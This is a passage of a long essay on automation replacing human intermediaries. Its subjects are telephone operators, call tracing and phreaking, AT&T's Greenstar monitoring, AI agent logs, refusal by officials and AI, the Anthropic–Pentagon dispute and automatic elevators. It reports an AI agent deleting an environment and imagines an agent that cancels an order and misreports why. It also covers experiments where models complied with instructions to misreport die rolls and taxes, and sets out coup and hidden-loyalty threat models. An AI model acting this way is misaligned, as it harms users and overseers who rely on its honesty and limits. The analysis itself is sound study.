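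The calls began before the alarm about them. Senator Long read out a letter from a man whose wife had been receiving them for more than 20 years. Automatic Electric, which supplied the independent telephone companies, had made tracing equipment since 1935.

The monthly complaint totals are a poor guide to how fast the problem grew. *Abusive and Harassing Telephone Calls* (1968), the transcript of a later hearing by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, shows complaints rising from 37,332 in February 1966, when the Bell System began compiling them, to 68,193 in August, then falling to 51,439 in December. That year Bell was training 25,000 employees to handle complaints and advertising its help in newspapers. Kertz attributed at least part of the rise to these offers of help. Rosel Hyde, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the telephone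 companies, also thought publicity might have encouraged more people to ask for help.

Complaint rates also varied widely by place. In March 1966, Washington, D.C., had 2,704 complaints per million customer accounts, while Mississippi had 152. City life or a greater willingness to complain could explain the gap. A proper test would compare manual and dial exchanges in the same year, or the same town before and after conversion, but Bell's tables do not separate the two kinds of exchange.

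There is better evidence that dialling made abusers harder to catch. French said complaints snowballed while he had to tell customers he could do nothing, and fell sharply once he began tracing calls. This was one manager's impression, but he had tried both approaches.

The national figures are less encouraging. The Bell companies identified 943 lines in October 1967, three times as many as in March 1966, and convictions in their areas rose from 358 in 1965 to 1,105 in 1967, but the number of complaints did not fall. Kertz said that only 3 per cent of the people convicted in 1965 had offended again, so catching someone may have stopped that person without discouraging others. Some callers may have been impossible to deter. In about 400 cases AT&T analysed, roughly a third of the callers were mentally ill and another third were juveniles playing pranks. The rest included people involved in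 divorces, business disputes and strikes.

### Free calls and the Greenstar programme

Operators controlled the long-distance network's switches with tones that travelled over the same circuits as callers' voices. As the broadcast *Phone Phreaks* explained, anyone who could reproduce the tones could direct a call as an operator did. An operator at the other end might have asked an unfamiliar colleague who she was, but the switches could not identify the sender and responded to anyone who used the right tones.

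People who explored the network in this way called themselves phone phreaks. Bell found the first "blue box", a device for making the tones, in 1961. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in a Bell System magazine from about 1978, Gum and Oxford report that the company lost some $27 million in a year to all kinds of long-distance fraud. It could prove that electronic devices caused about $1 million in losses a year, though the true figure might have been many times greater.

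The magazine also describes the simpler methods of using an invalid credit card number and charging a call to someone who had not agreed to pay. These usually involved lying to an operator, so having a person on the line did not always prevent fraud.

Fraud could also make the company's records point to the wrong person. An interview printed with the article describes a court hearing where a Bell security official testified that a well-known phreak's calls had been billed to unsuspecting customers. The phreak denied it.

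AT&T responded by monitoring its long-distance lines. Gum and Oxford write that Bell Laboratories developed fully automatic units to scan the lines for electronic fraud, and that privacy was "a prime consideration". Lapsley's *Exploding the Phone*, a history based on interviews and declassified documents, describes a project called Greenstar that tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them. Gum and Oxford do not mention Greenstar by name, but the units they describe were probably part of the same effort. Their assurance about privacy is hard to reconcile with the recordings, which a person could play back even if a machine chose which calls to record.

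Greenstar's 33 million calls were not many compared with the number all the operators connected. At the planning figure of 230 calls an hour, a full-time operator would connect about 460,000 calls a year, so about seventy operators could have handled the Greenstar total in a year. But Greenstar collected calls from many places for one organisation and kept recordings, so it could monitor far more people than any one operator could. A great many of them had never cheated the company, and they had no way of knowing they were being monitored.

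Greenstar was apparently not the only large monitoring programme. Time reported Senator Long's statement that AT&T had monitored 36 million calls in 1965. No telephones were exempt, including those of state governors, and Long said that even the chairman of the FCC had only just learned of the monitoring. It may have been AT&T's routine checking of service quality, so the figure should not be added to Lapsley's.

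A record of calls could be intrusive even if it contained no speech. Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman who sponsored one of the bills against abusive calls, praised the telephone companies' efforts to trace callers. But he warned the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce about computers that recorded the time and both numbers of every call. He feared that someone would eventually combine these records with tax, military and social security files in a central data bank.

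The new equipment was also harder for the public to understand. In *Who's Listening to Your Calls?*, an excerpt from a 1980 article, Selfridge and Schwartz (2013) pointed out that most people could see how an operator plugged in cords, but few could follow a computer program that did the same job. They also warned that the test board in an electronic exchange could be a powerful eavesdropping tool.

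### When an AI agent writes the record

An AI agent often acts through a person's account. Amazon's Kiro agent, for example, had inherited an engineer's access when it deleted the environment it was working on. In a log that showed only the account, the deletion would have looked like the engineer's. To attribute such an action properly, an investigator has to find out which agent took it, on whose instructions and with what permission.

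Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much of this information outsiders can learn about agent systems. They read 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mainly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They judged how clearly each one described various functions, including the seven below.

| Function | Clear | Partly described | Unclear or absent |
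|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| A record of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits on its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A check before an action with serious consequences | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| A check of the result that is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

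Three of the rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did the main coding. Many of the papers were about what agents can do, so their authors had little reason to describe an appeals process. The counts therefore measure what the documents reveal, and companies may have controls they do not publish. Even so, a reader could usually learn how a system recorded its actions, but rarely how anyone could dispute them.

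Agents can leave much better records than people do. A coding agent's log can include every command it ran, every file it changed and every test result. A clerk who matches invoices to orders leaves almost no record of what she read or why she hesitated. If a firm keeps its agents' logs, it may be able to reconstruct mistakes it could never have explained when people did the work.

The log is less useful if the agent wrote it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also supply the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence that justify the action. Suppose a supplier emails to say that a delivery will be late, and an agent misreads the message, cancels the order and reports that the supplier asked it to. A manager who reads only this report has no reason to doubt it. If she asks the agent to check, it may misread the email again, and so may a second copy of the same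 model. For this reason, Shi and DiFranzo did not automatically count another call to the same model as an independent check.

To find the mistake, the manager needs the email as the agent received it and the order system's own record of the command. The false trouble card was similarly reliable because the exchange's control equipment produced it and the caller could not alter it. An operator who asked callers for their numbers had to rely on their honesty. A firm can have the software that carries out an agent's commands save each command, along with what the agent had read, where the agent cannot change them.

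Even a complete record of commands does not show that the agent had permission to give them. Shi and DiFranzo note that a log may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised it to write to that person. They cite a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues to limit the scope of an agent's authority and make that authority auditable and revocable. If the firm gives each action an identifier and records the permission under it, an investigator can trace the message back to the person who allowed it.

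People outside the firm may not know there is anything to investigate. If one traveller's agent cancels a booking for the whole party, the others may learn only that their seats are gone. They cannot see the agent's log and have no identifier to quote when they complain. The victims of abusive calls in 1966 at least knew which company to ring, and it had staff whose job was to help them. Only one document in Shi and DiFranzo's collection clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI systems that people can contest, not about a working agent.

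More detailed logs would help investigators but would also raise Gallagher's worry again. An agent's log can contain customers' messages, passwords and the work of employees who never chose to use the agent. Shi and DiFranzo recommend limits on who can see the records and how long a firm keeps them. They also suggest giving each reader only the relevant part, linked to the same action identifier so that nobody can substitute a different account unnoticed. Without such limits, a firm that saves everything to investigate one bad payment will also have a searchable record of its employees' working days.

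## Refusing and reporting wrongdoing

A log can usually show who gave an improper order only after someone has carried it out, but the person told to carry it out can sometimes stop it first. *Refusal* here means that an intermediary declines to do her part in an action because she objects to it. Unlike catching an error, which helps the person giving the instruction get what he intended, refusal keeps him from getting it.

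If a manager tells the clerk who matches invoices to approve one for goods that never arrived, she has four ways to resist:

- *declining*, by not approving the invoice;
- *delaying*, by leaving it at the bottom of the pile in the hope that he gives up;
- *leaking*, by telling an auditor, a regulator or a newspaper;
- *striking*, by stopping work together with her colleagues.

If one clerk refuses, the manager can ask another. A single leak may stop him, because the auditor needs to hear about the invoice only once. A strike takes many people, as when New York's elevator operators stopped work in 1945. To refuse, leak or strike, a clerk first has to understand what the order is for. A B operator at a telephone switchboard heard only a number from a colleague, so she had nothing to object to.

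### Strowger's missing customers

An operator who could refuse to connect a call could also misdirect it on purpose. In the best-known story about telephone automation, Almon Strowger, the undertaker who invented the automatic switch, supposedly did so because an operator was sending his customers to a rival.

The story has several versions, and Farley writes in *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* that he can confirm none of them. In some, operators told Strowger's callers that his line was busy, or cut them off. In others, they put the calls through to a competitor. The operator blamed is the competitor's wife or daughter, and the town is Kansas City or Topeka. The most specific version comes from a history of Southwestern Bell. In it, a close friend of Strowger's died in Topeka, the family took the body to another undertaker, and Strowger claimed that the operator had redirected their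 call. His claim shows only that he suspected her, because the family may have preferred the other firm.

Strowger's quarrels with his telephone company are better documented. Farley recounts that a repair crew once traced his dead line to a hanging sign that flapped against exposed telephone contacts and shorted them. At least some of his missing calls may have had an innocent cause. During the same visit, Strowger showed the company's assistant general manager a model of an automatic switch.

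There is fairly good evidence that Strowger suspected the operators, but not that they diverted his calls. According to MIT Technology Review's *No Operator, Please* (2000), most historians accept that this suspicion motivated him, although the details are disputed. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, calls the story "industry lore". In 99% Invisible's *Strowger Switch + Purple Reign Redux*, the presenter admits that the story is hard to verify but tells it anyway "because I really like it". That appeal probably explains much of the story's success.

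Whether or not it happened, little in a manual exchange would have prevented it. Callers could not see where the operator put the plug, and local calls left no record. The operator could also have kept people waiting because she disliked their accent, religion or race. A dial exchange connected anyone who dialled correctly, whatever the telephone company's staff thought of them. Price notes that the independent companies advertised automatic service as confidential and free of operators' mistakes. Staff could no longer refuse to connect a swindler, though few customers would have minded.

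People who refuse on grounds of conscience can usually admit what they are doing, whereas the operator in the story would have had to hide it. Delay is harder to judge, because a clerk who objects to a policy and a clerk who wants a bribe may both say they are busy.

### Why leaders need willing staff

Several writers on AI see the power to refuse as a restraint on governments, and fear that automation will remove it. Their argument has four premises:

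1. An order has no effect until many people carry it out.
2. Those people have consciences of their own, and some will resist an order they think is wrong.
3. Leaders who expect resistance hold back, or fail if they go ahead.
4. AI systems can do these people's work, and will obey whoever controls them.

If all four are true, a leader who replaces staff with AI can do things the staff would have prevented. The argument applies to companies too, though most of its advocates write about states.

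The first premise, that leaders need people to carry out their orders, is the least controversial. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, point out that a president's executive orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. They were writing when DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, was reportedly planning to replace federal employees with machines. In their view, the number of civil servants and how long they stay act as "ballast" against sudden change. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, extends the point to soldiers and the wider workforce, on whom even dictators depend.

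Officials who resist orders slow good policies as well as bad ones, and no one has found a way to make them obstruct only the bad ones. Voters may elect a government to change something, only for officials to delay it. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could, in theory, let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. Faithful execution of orders also makes an unelected official's power legitimate. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, cite the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal civil servant carries out a superior's order as if he agreed with it. They see a trade-off between putting legislation into effect promptly and what they call stewardship, the long-term stability that a slower and more independent civil service provides.

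The second premise is that officials may resist or report instructions they disagree with. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, a December 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore describes government offices as places of real disagreement, where staff challenge their bosses and are slow to act on decisions they dislike. He considers this resistance a protection against tyranny. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, argue that among many officials with different moral views, someone is likely to question an instruction or report it. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) give the example of a career civil servant in Donald Trump's first term whose disclosure drew attention to the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, after which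 impeachment proceedings followed.

Most officials do as they are told most of the time, and governments design their jobs to encourage this. Schmitz and Bryson describe a "public service bargain", in which officials give up some of their discretion in exchange for job security and take little blame for decisions made within the rules. An official who refuses an order risks losing these protections.

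The discretion that lets officials resist a minister also lets them give contracts to their relatives. Livermore discusses Albania, whose government has announced that an AI system will choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, in order to end corruption. He accepts that this may be a defensible use of AI, but he sees a drawback. Local officials may also use contracts to bring new communities into politics or to build alliances that challenge the governing coalition, and an algorithm designed to stop corruption could stop this too.

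The argument can still hold if most people obey, however, because a single disclosure can be enough, as it was in the Ukraine case. Widespread obedience is a more serious objection to relying on people to refuse, since a leader can turn to someone else.

The third premise is hard to test because a leader who drops a plan that the staff would not accept rarely says so. Leaders may also need fewer willing people than the argument suggests. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

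The number of people who have to know may matter more. If AT&T had used operators for its Greenstar monitoring, dozens would have had to know about it, and any one of them could have told a newspaper. Because automatic units scanned the lines, AT&T could presumably keep the secret among fewer people.

The warning about AI depends on the fourth premise. Dismissing and replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge task, but Schneier and Sanders argue that a leader could redirect an automated welfare programme to favour one group by changing a single prompt. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a ruler with AI systems more capable than the best human experts, well beyond those of 2025, could replace striking workers and eventually even the people who had helped him seize power. Livermore writes that an algorithm "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders".

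That last claim is too strong, because developers already train AI systems to refuse some instructions. Researchers can measure how often an AI agent refuses an instruction compared with a person given the same one.

### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison as part of a series of 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They recruited participants online and aimed for samples that resembled the US population.

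Most of the experiments used a game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each result, and earned the reported number in cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

The first two experiments tested the people who give instructions. In the first, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the task to a simple program. Of those who delegated, some had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others chose an honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest set of examples for the program to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

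About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who used the dial. The second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The dial matters for refusal because its users did not have to ask for a lie. A clerk told to report a 2 as a 6 can object to the instruction or show it to an auditor. If her manager instead sets a program to maximise profit, there is no such instruction to object to or show an auditor.

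In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for an AI agent. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, each carrying out four sets of instructions without knowing whether the writer had intended them for a person or a machine. The researchers paid them to comply, picking one of the four sets at random and giving five cents for each report in it that matched what the writer wanted. The researchers also gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, and later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3.

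People and machines almost always complied with requests for honesty. When the writer wanted sixes throughout, people complied in roughly 40 per cent of cases, Llama in 79 per cent and each of the other three models in 98 per cent. The model figures come from only 55 instructions, but the gap between people and models is too large to be due to chance. It also remained when people and machines received instructions meant for each other.

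Another study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it and pay a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. The analysis covered 695 people's instructions, which 869 other people and the same four models carried out. The table shows what these agents did when the writer of the instructions wanted to declare nothing.

| Agent's response | People | AI agents |
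|---|---|---|
| Declared all the income | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared nothing, as asked | 26% | 61% |

The AI agents were fully honest as often as the people were. Among those that were not fully honest, people tended to declare part of the income, while the AI agents nearly always declared none. A partial declaration is a weak form of refusal, but the Red Cross still gets some of its money.

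Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would make the models refuse. They used a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the die was dishonest, and a flat prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each one either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the user's message. The prohibition at the end of the user's message was the most effective. In the die game, it was the only warning that stopped the three newer models from mostly complying, whereas all six combinations of wording and position worked on GPT-4. In the tax game, each of the three warnings produced mainly honest returns when placed at the end of the user's message, except with Llama.

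The best safeguard, a prohibition on cheating, is awkward to use. A user who wants to cheat will not add one. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a separate rule for it.

These compliance rates are a poor guide to how often current models would refuse, because they come from models released in 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. The results may also overstate how often people would refuse at work, because the participants were refusing a stranger and had at most 50 cents to lose in the die game, or a dollar in the tax game. A clerk who refuses her manager may lose her job, so the gap between people and machines could be smaller in an office.

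When participants could pick an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. In the die game, the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. The difference in the tax game was small, with writers intending machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and people 85 per cent. But the researchers expect AI to make delegation more common, which would increase the total amount of cheating even if people asked for it no more often.

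### Building AI that refuses illegal orders

If developers can train a model to refuse, they could in principle build AI systems that follow the law even when their users tell them to break it. Forethought recommends that developers write this requirement into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and into their contracts with governments. It also wants AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or give a future model a hidden loyalty.

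A law-following AI agent could be more reliable than an official because it would have no pension to lose and no relatives seeking contracts. Developers could also test its refusals before anyone relied on it, whereas no government can test in advance whether a civil servant would refuse.

Of the four forms of refusal, though, developers would probably want an agent only to decline. An agent that secretly delayed work it disagreed with would be deceiving its users. One that leaked would have to decide when a private instruction was serious enough to report, a problem companies already face with dangerous users. A strike by AI systems would look to most people like a loss of control. But declining is also the easiest form for a determined leader to get around, by switching to another model or removing the safeguard.

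Obeying the law would also leave gaps. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine three cases. In the first, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and they carry out an unethical one that later helps someone seize power. In the second, a military trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state but does not specify which comes first. In the third, a popular president demands systems with only minimal legal checks, and the courts let the plan go ahead.

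Even a clear rule may fail if the agent lacks the facts. An AI agent told to approve an invoice cannot tell that the goods never arrived unless someone has given it the delivery records. A clerk in the building might have noticed the empty loading bay. An agent with a hidden loyalty would be harder still to guard against, because it could follow the law in every test and later obey someone else. Forethought therefore recommends that developers have their models, training data and code audited for such loyalties.

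### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's refusal led to a dispute with the US military. The company, which develops the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred customers from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) traces what followed from a court's opinion.

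In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

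Building Claude to follow the law would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, since the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses only. They disagreed about orders that the law might allow but that Anthropic was unwilling to support. Similarly, officials who deliberately delay a decision often object to something that the law might allow.

The Pentagon's main concern was whether it could rely on Claude. An under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and the model itself. He also doubted that the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of it in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court media reports that linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The company suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. At a hearing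 in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, presented trust as the main issue and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". It argued that Congress had written the law for use against hostile states and other bad actors, not against an American company that was open about its terms.

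The Pentagon had made its designation under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute in her case but held that the law before it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, was broader. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from an association of technology companies, compares the two decisions.

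The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. They were not reassured by the lack of a kill switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety.

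Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She did not believe the law should cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. On her reading, the law would cover an operator who secretly sent Strowger's callers to a rival but not one who told them she would not connect them, whereas the majority's reading would cover both.

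On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

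Both sides have a point. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. But Anthropic had stated its limits in its contracts, and the Pentagon could have bought another model without calling the company a security risk. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the next supplier will be less likely to refuse.

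Where people do the work, analysts, pilots and lawyers can each object to a particular operation after seeing the details. Anthropic's refusal covered two whole categories in advance and depended on one company's decision. It was also public, so a court could review it, which rarely happens when an official quietly delays something.

Goodwin and Salem find it worrying that Anthropic's resolve, rather than a law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. They want Congress to ban contractors from supplying AI for such weapons or for mass surveillance, or to make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for either. They also want career officials to warn legislators about problems with the government's use of AI. For that to work, agencies would have to keep enough officials close to the systems to notice what the systems were doing.

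## Public trust in machines without operators

People *trust* a machine when they are willing to rely on it, and the machine is *trustworthy* if relying on it goes well. People may avoid a safe machine or rely on a dangerous one, so the Pentagon's doubts about Claude did not settle whether Claude was reliable. Surveys and ticket sales can measure trust, but trustworthiness can be measured only by results, such as accidents per journey.

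### Passengers who walked back out

Passengers relied every day on hand-driven elevators that could injure them badly. As Henn reported in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, businessmen used to jump into a car as it left. If one tripped and landed half inside, the operator had no time to stop. Yet the historian Lee Gray says that when people first encountered a car with no operator, they stepped in, looked around, stepped out and went to find the operator.

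By the early 1950s the engineer Charles Lerch considered automatic elevators safer, though he gave no accident figures. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* recounts that in 1954 The New Yorker credited them with "more than human adroitness" but said the public "remains leery of" them.

The distrust was also less widespread than is usually claimed. In 1936 the journalist Victor Bernstein reported in *Vertical Traffic* that nearly 60 per cent of the 1,675 passenger elevators in the Bronx were already automatic. Thousands of New Yorkers must have pressed the buttons at home without worrying about it. Manhattan still depended on operators, which Bernstein explained on technical grounds. The automatic cars of the time, he wrote, suited private houses and small apartment buildings but not skyscrapers.

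Henn says that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with elevators without operators, which were invented around 1900. Much of that delay had little to do with comfort. According to Time's *Goods & Services*, Otis said that self-service first became practical in busy office buildings with the electronically controlled system it installed around 1950 in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois. The system cost only 2½ per cent more to install than elevators with operators. Passengers' nervousness can still explain why some owners hesitated after that.

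### Elevators that talked

Some building owners bought automatic elevators and put operators in them anyway. The New Yorker explained that the operators would stay until tenants had "become brave enough to do their own button pushing". Until then, the owners were paying for the automatic controls as well as the operators' wages, which the controls were supposed to save.

Westinghouse, Otis's competitor, tried to shorten this period with its "Phantom Voice". It introduced the system in the summer of 1954 in one of ten automatic elevators at the National Distillers Building in New York. A tape player in the machine room sent recorded messages by cable to a loudspeaker hidden in the car.

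The New Yorker's reporter tested the elevator. When he hesitated, the loudspeaker told him to press his floor button, and when he held the door, it told him to let go. When he pressed the red emergency button, the car stopped and a message explained why it had stopped and how to restart it. If the machinery failed, a different message asked passengers to ring the alarm bell for the engineer. Popular Science reported that they could also talk to an engineer through the car's speaker. A 1960 handbook listed six standard messages, including "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation."

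Otis followed in June 1955 with "Elevoice", which played messages from a magnetic drum that turned once every three seconds. It announced floors, asked passengers to choose a floor and step back, and warned anyone who was delaying the door. Otis offered buyers a choice of voices, including a Bostonian, an Atlantan and "a well-known movie actress". A department store could have it announce the day's bargains at each floor.

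The New Yorker wrote that owners would dismiss the elevator operators and silence the recorded voices once tenants were used to the buttons. The magazine preferred a talking elevator to a talking operator because the elevator would not stop to tell a joke or sell sweepstakes tickets.

Makers also ran advertisements that showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the elevator. Henn calls the red stop button the greatest calming device of all, though the Otis house elevator of 1898 already had one. The 1950s recordings added an explanation of the button and directed passengers to a telephone in a real emergency.

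Henn says that these measures worked. Westinghouse could have checked by comparing how often people walked out of the talking car and its nine silent neighbours, but Gray's history mentions no such count. Some unease lasted. In Pessimists Archive's *Do You Know What the Elevator Thinks?* (1957), a newspaper humorist imagined the automatic door thinking, "Gotcha this time: SNAP!" The young women who would not board an empty car in 1963 were afraid of other passengers, a fear that a recording about buttons could not relieve.

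### Did the 1945 strike win people over?

A popular explanation for the change is the September 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators. In Henn's version, the strike kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners then demanded a change, and the industry set out to persuade the public.

The strike was large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages Caused by Labor-Management Disputes in 1945* (1946) records that 15,000 workers stopped work for about six days from 24 September over a War Labor Board decision on wages and hours. The Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that thousands of people climbed the stairs of office buildings, including the Empire State Building, on the first day. Another newspaper report, *Commercial Life Paralysed*, stated that by the end of the second day the strike had reached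 2,000 buildings and about 250,000 clothing workers were idle.

The larger figures are harder to check. The union's own history also gives 1.5 million, but attributes it only to "reports". That would be a hundred people kept from work for every striker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only the workers directly involved, because it thought the secondary effects of strikes could not be measured. The tax figure looks doubtful, because $100 million divided among 1.5 million people is about $67 each, which is probably more than most of them earned in a week.

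Many of those who stayed away were also supporting the strikers. The clothing workers refused to cross the picket lines as well as climb the stairs, so automatic elevators would not have brought them in. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on the strike, emphasises how firmly workers respected each other's pickets.

If the strike had turned the public towards automation, New York should have changed early and quickly. The dates do not fit this well:

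- New York had already been through a longer strike. In March 1936 more than 10,000 strikers in 2,500 buildings stayed out for a fortnight, according to Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936). Tenants "quickly learned how to run their own elevators", a satirical columnist wrote in The Harvard Crimson's *Horns and Claws*. Office buildings still kept their operators.
- New Orleans had Otis' operatorless system in October 1950, a few months after Dallas, as Southeastern Architectural Archive's *The Autotronic Elevator* (2011) notes. In 1953 manufacturers said that Chicago led the country in fully automatic office elevators, according to the clipping in Pessimists Archive on the Chicago union's campaign.
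- The Empire State Building, whose stairs had made the news in 1945, planned to start installing automatic elevators in December 1963.

National employment figures from the Census Bureau support the same conclusion. The country had about 87,000 elevator operators in 1940, 94,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. The number was higher five years after the strike than five years before it, and more than twice as many jobs disappeared in the 1960s as in the 1950s.

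These figures don't rule out a smaller effect. New buildings take years to plan, and the number of operators may have peaked before 1950. If Thomas Shortman's union figures are right, New York also lost its operators faster than the rest of the country after 1950. The strike probably made some owners more eager to get rid of operators, but that doesn't mean passengers felt the same way. Nine years after the strike, The New Yorker still described passengers as wary.

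### Senators against the dial

People objected to the dial telephone because it made extra work for them, though few thought it would hurt them. The best-known protest came from the United States Senate.

In the spring of 1930 Carter Glass of Virginia proposed a resolution ordering the telephone company to remove every dial telephone from the Senate's side of the Capitol and the Senate's offices within 30 days. Its stated reason was that senators now had to "perform the duties of telephone operators". Henry Ashurst of Arizona said the Congressional Record could not legally be mailed if it printed what senators thought of the dial system. The Senate passed the resolution on 22 May without objection.

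Some of the younger senators turned out to like the dial. The day before the dial telephones were due to be removed, Millard Tydings of Maryland proposed letting each senator choose, and the dial's opponents blocked him. The telephone company ended the quarrel by offering telephones that could place calls either by dial or through an operator. Glass agreed, as long as he was not "pestered with the dial".

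The complaints about dial telephones were fairly accurate, which suggests that people who refuse a machine because it is awkward may understand it well. Clarence Dill of Washington said that a caller needed two hands and good light, and got a wrong number if he did not turn the dial far enough. The Richmond Fed notes that Bell managers had once objected to automatic switching for a similar reason, that it made customers do more of the work.

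The companies responded by teaching customers to dial. Brookline History (2009) reports that company representatives visited homes in Brookline, Massachusetts, to demonstrate the new telephones before 1,800 customers changed to dial on 14 July 1923. Bell Canada held public tutorials when it introduced dialling in Toronto in 1924. BCE's *The 1920s* reports that the company had 60,000 dial customers by the end of 1926. In a film described in The Public Domain Review's *How to use the Dial Telephone (1927)*, AT&T warned viewers not to dial before lifting the receiver or stop before the end of the number.

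Teaching callers to dial made telephone service better as well as more popular, because callers who dialed correctly reached the right person. An elevator recording that told passengers to press a button also did both, but the words "Be calm" could only change how passengers felt.

### What the operator's presence told passengers

The presence of an elevator operator suggested to passengers that somebody competent was in charge. Employers encouraged this impression. Operators came to wear military-style uniforms to emphasise that they were reliable and well trained (Chemung County Historical Society, 2025). At least one American municipal code required "a competent operator of reliable and industrious habits" in every passenger elevator that was not fully automatic. But a careless operator could wear the same uniform, so passengers may have trusted some operators more than those operators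 deserved.

The operator was also answerable. A passenger could complain to him on the spot or report him to the starter in the lobby, and the owner could dismiss him. Because he would fall with the car if it fell, his willingness to ride in it all day was some evidence that it was safe. The evidence was limited, since he needed the wages and could not see the state of the cables. A telephone operator gave callers no such assurance because she risked nothing by connecting them.

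A recorded voice can supply part of the first of these. When a message names the correct floor or reports that someone is holding the door, passengers learn that the equipment has detected what is happening, but they learn nothing about the brakes. A recording cannot be answerable, though it can direct passengers to someone who is, such as the engineer on the speaker, if he is at his post. It also does not share the passengers' danger, since the tape is in the machine room.

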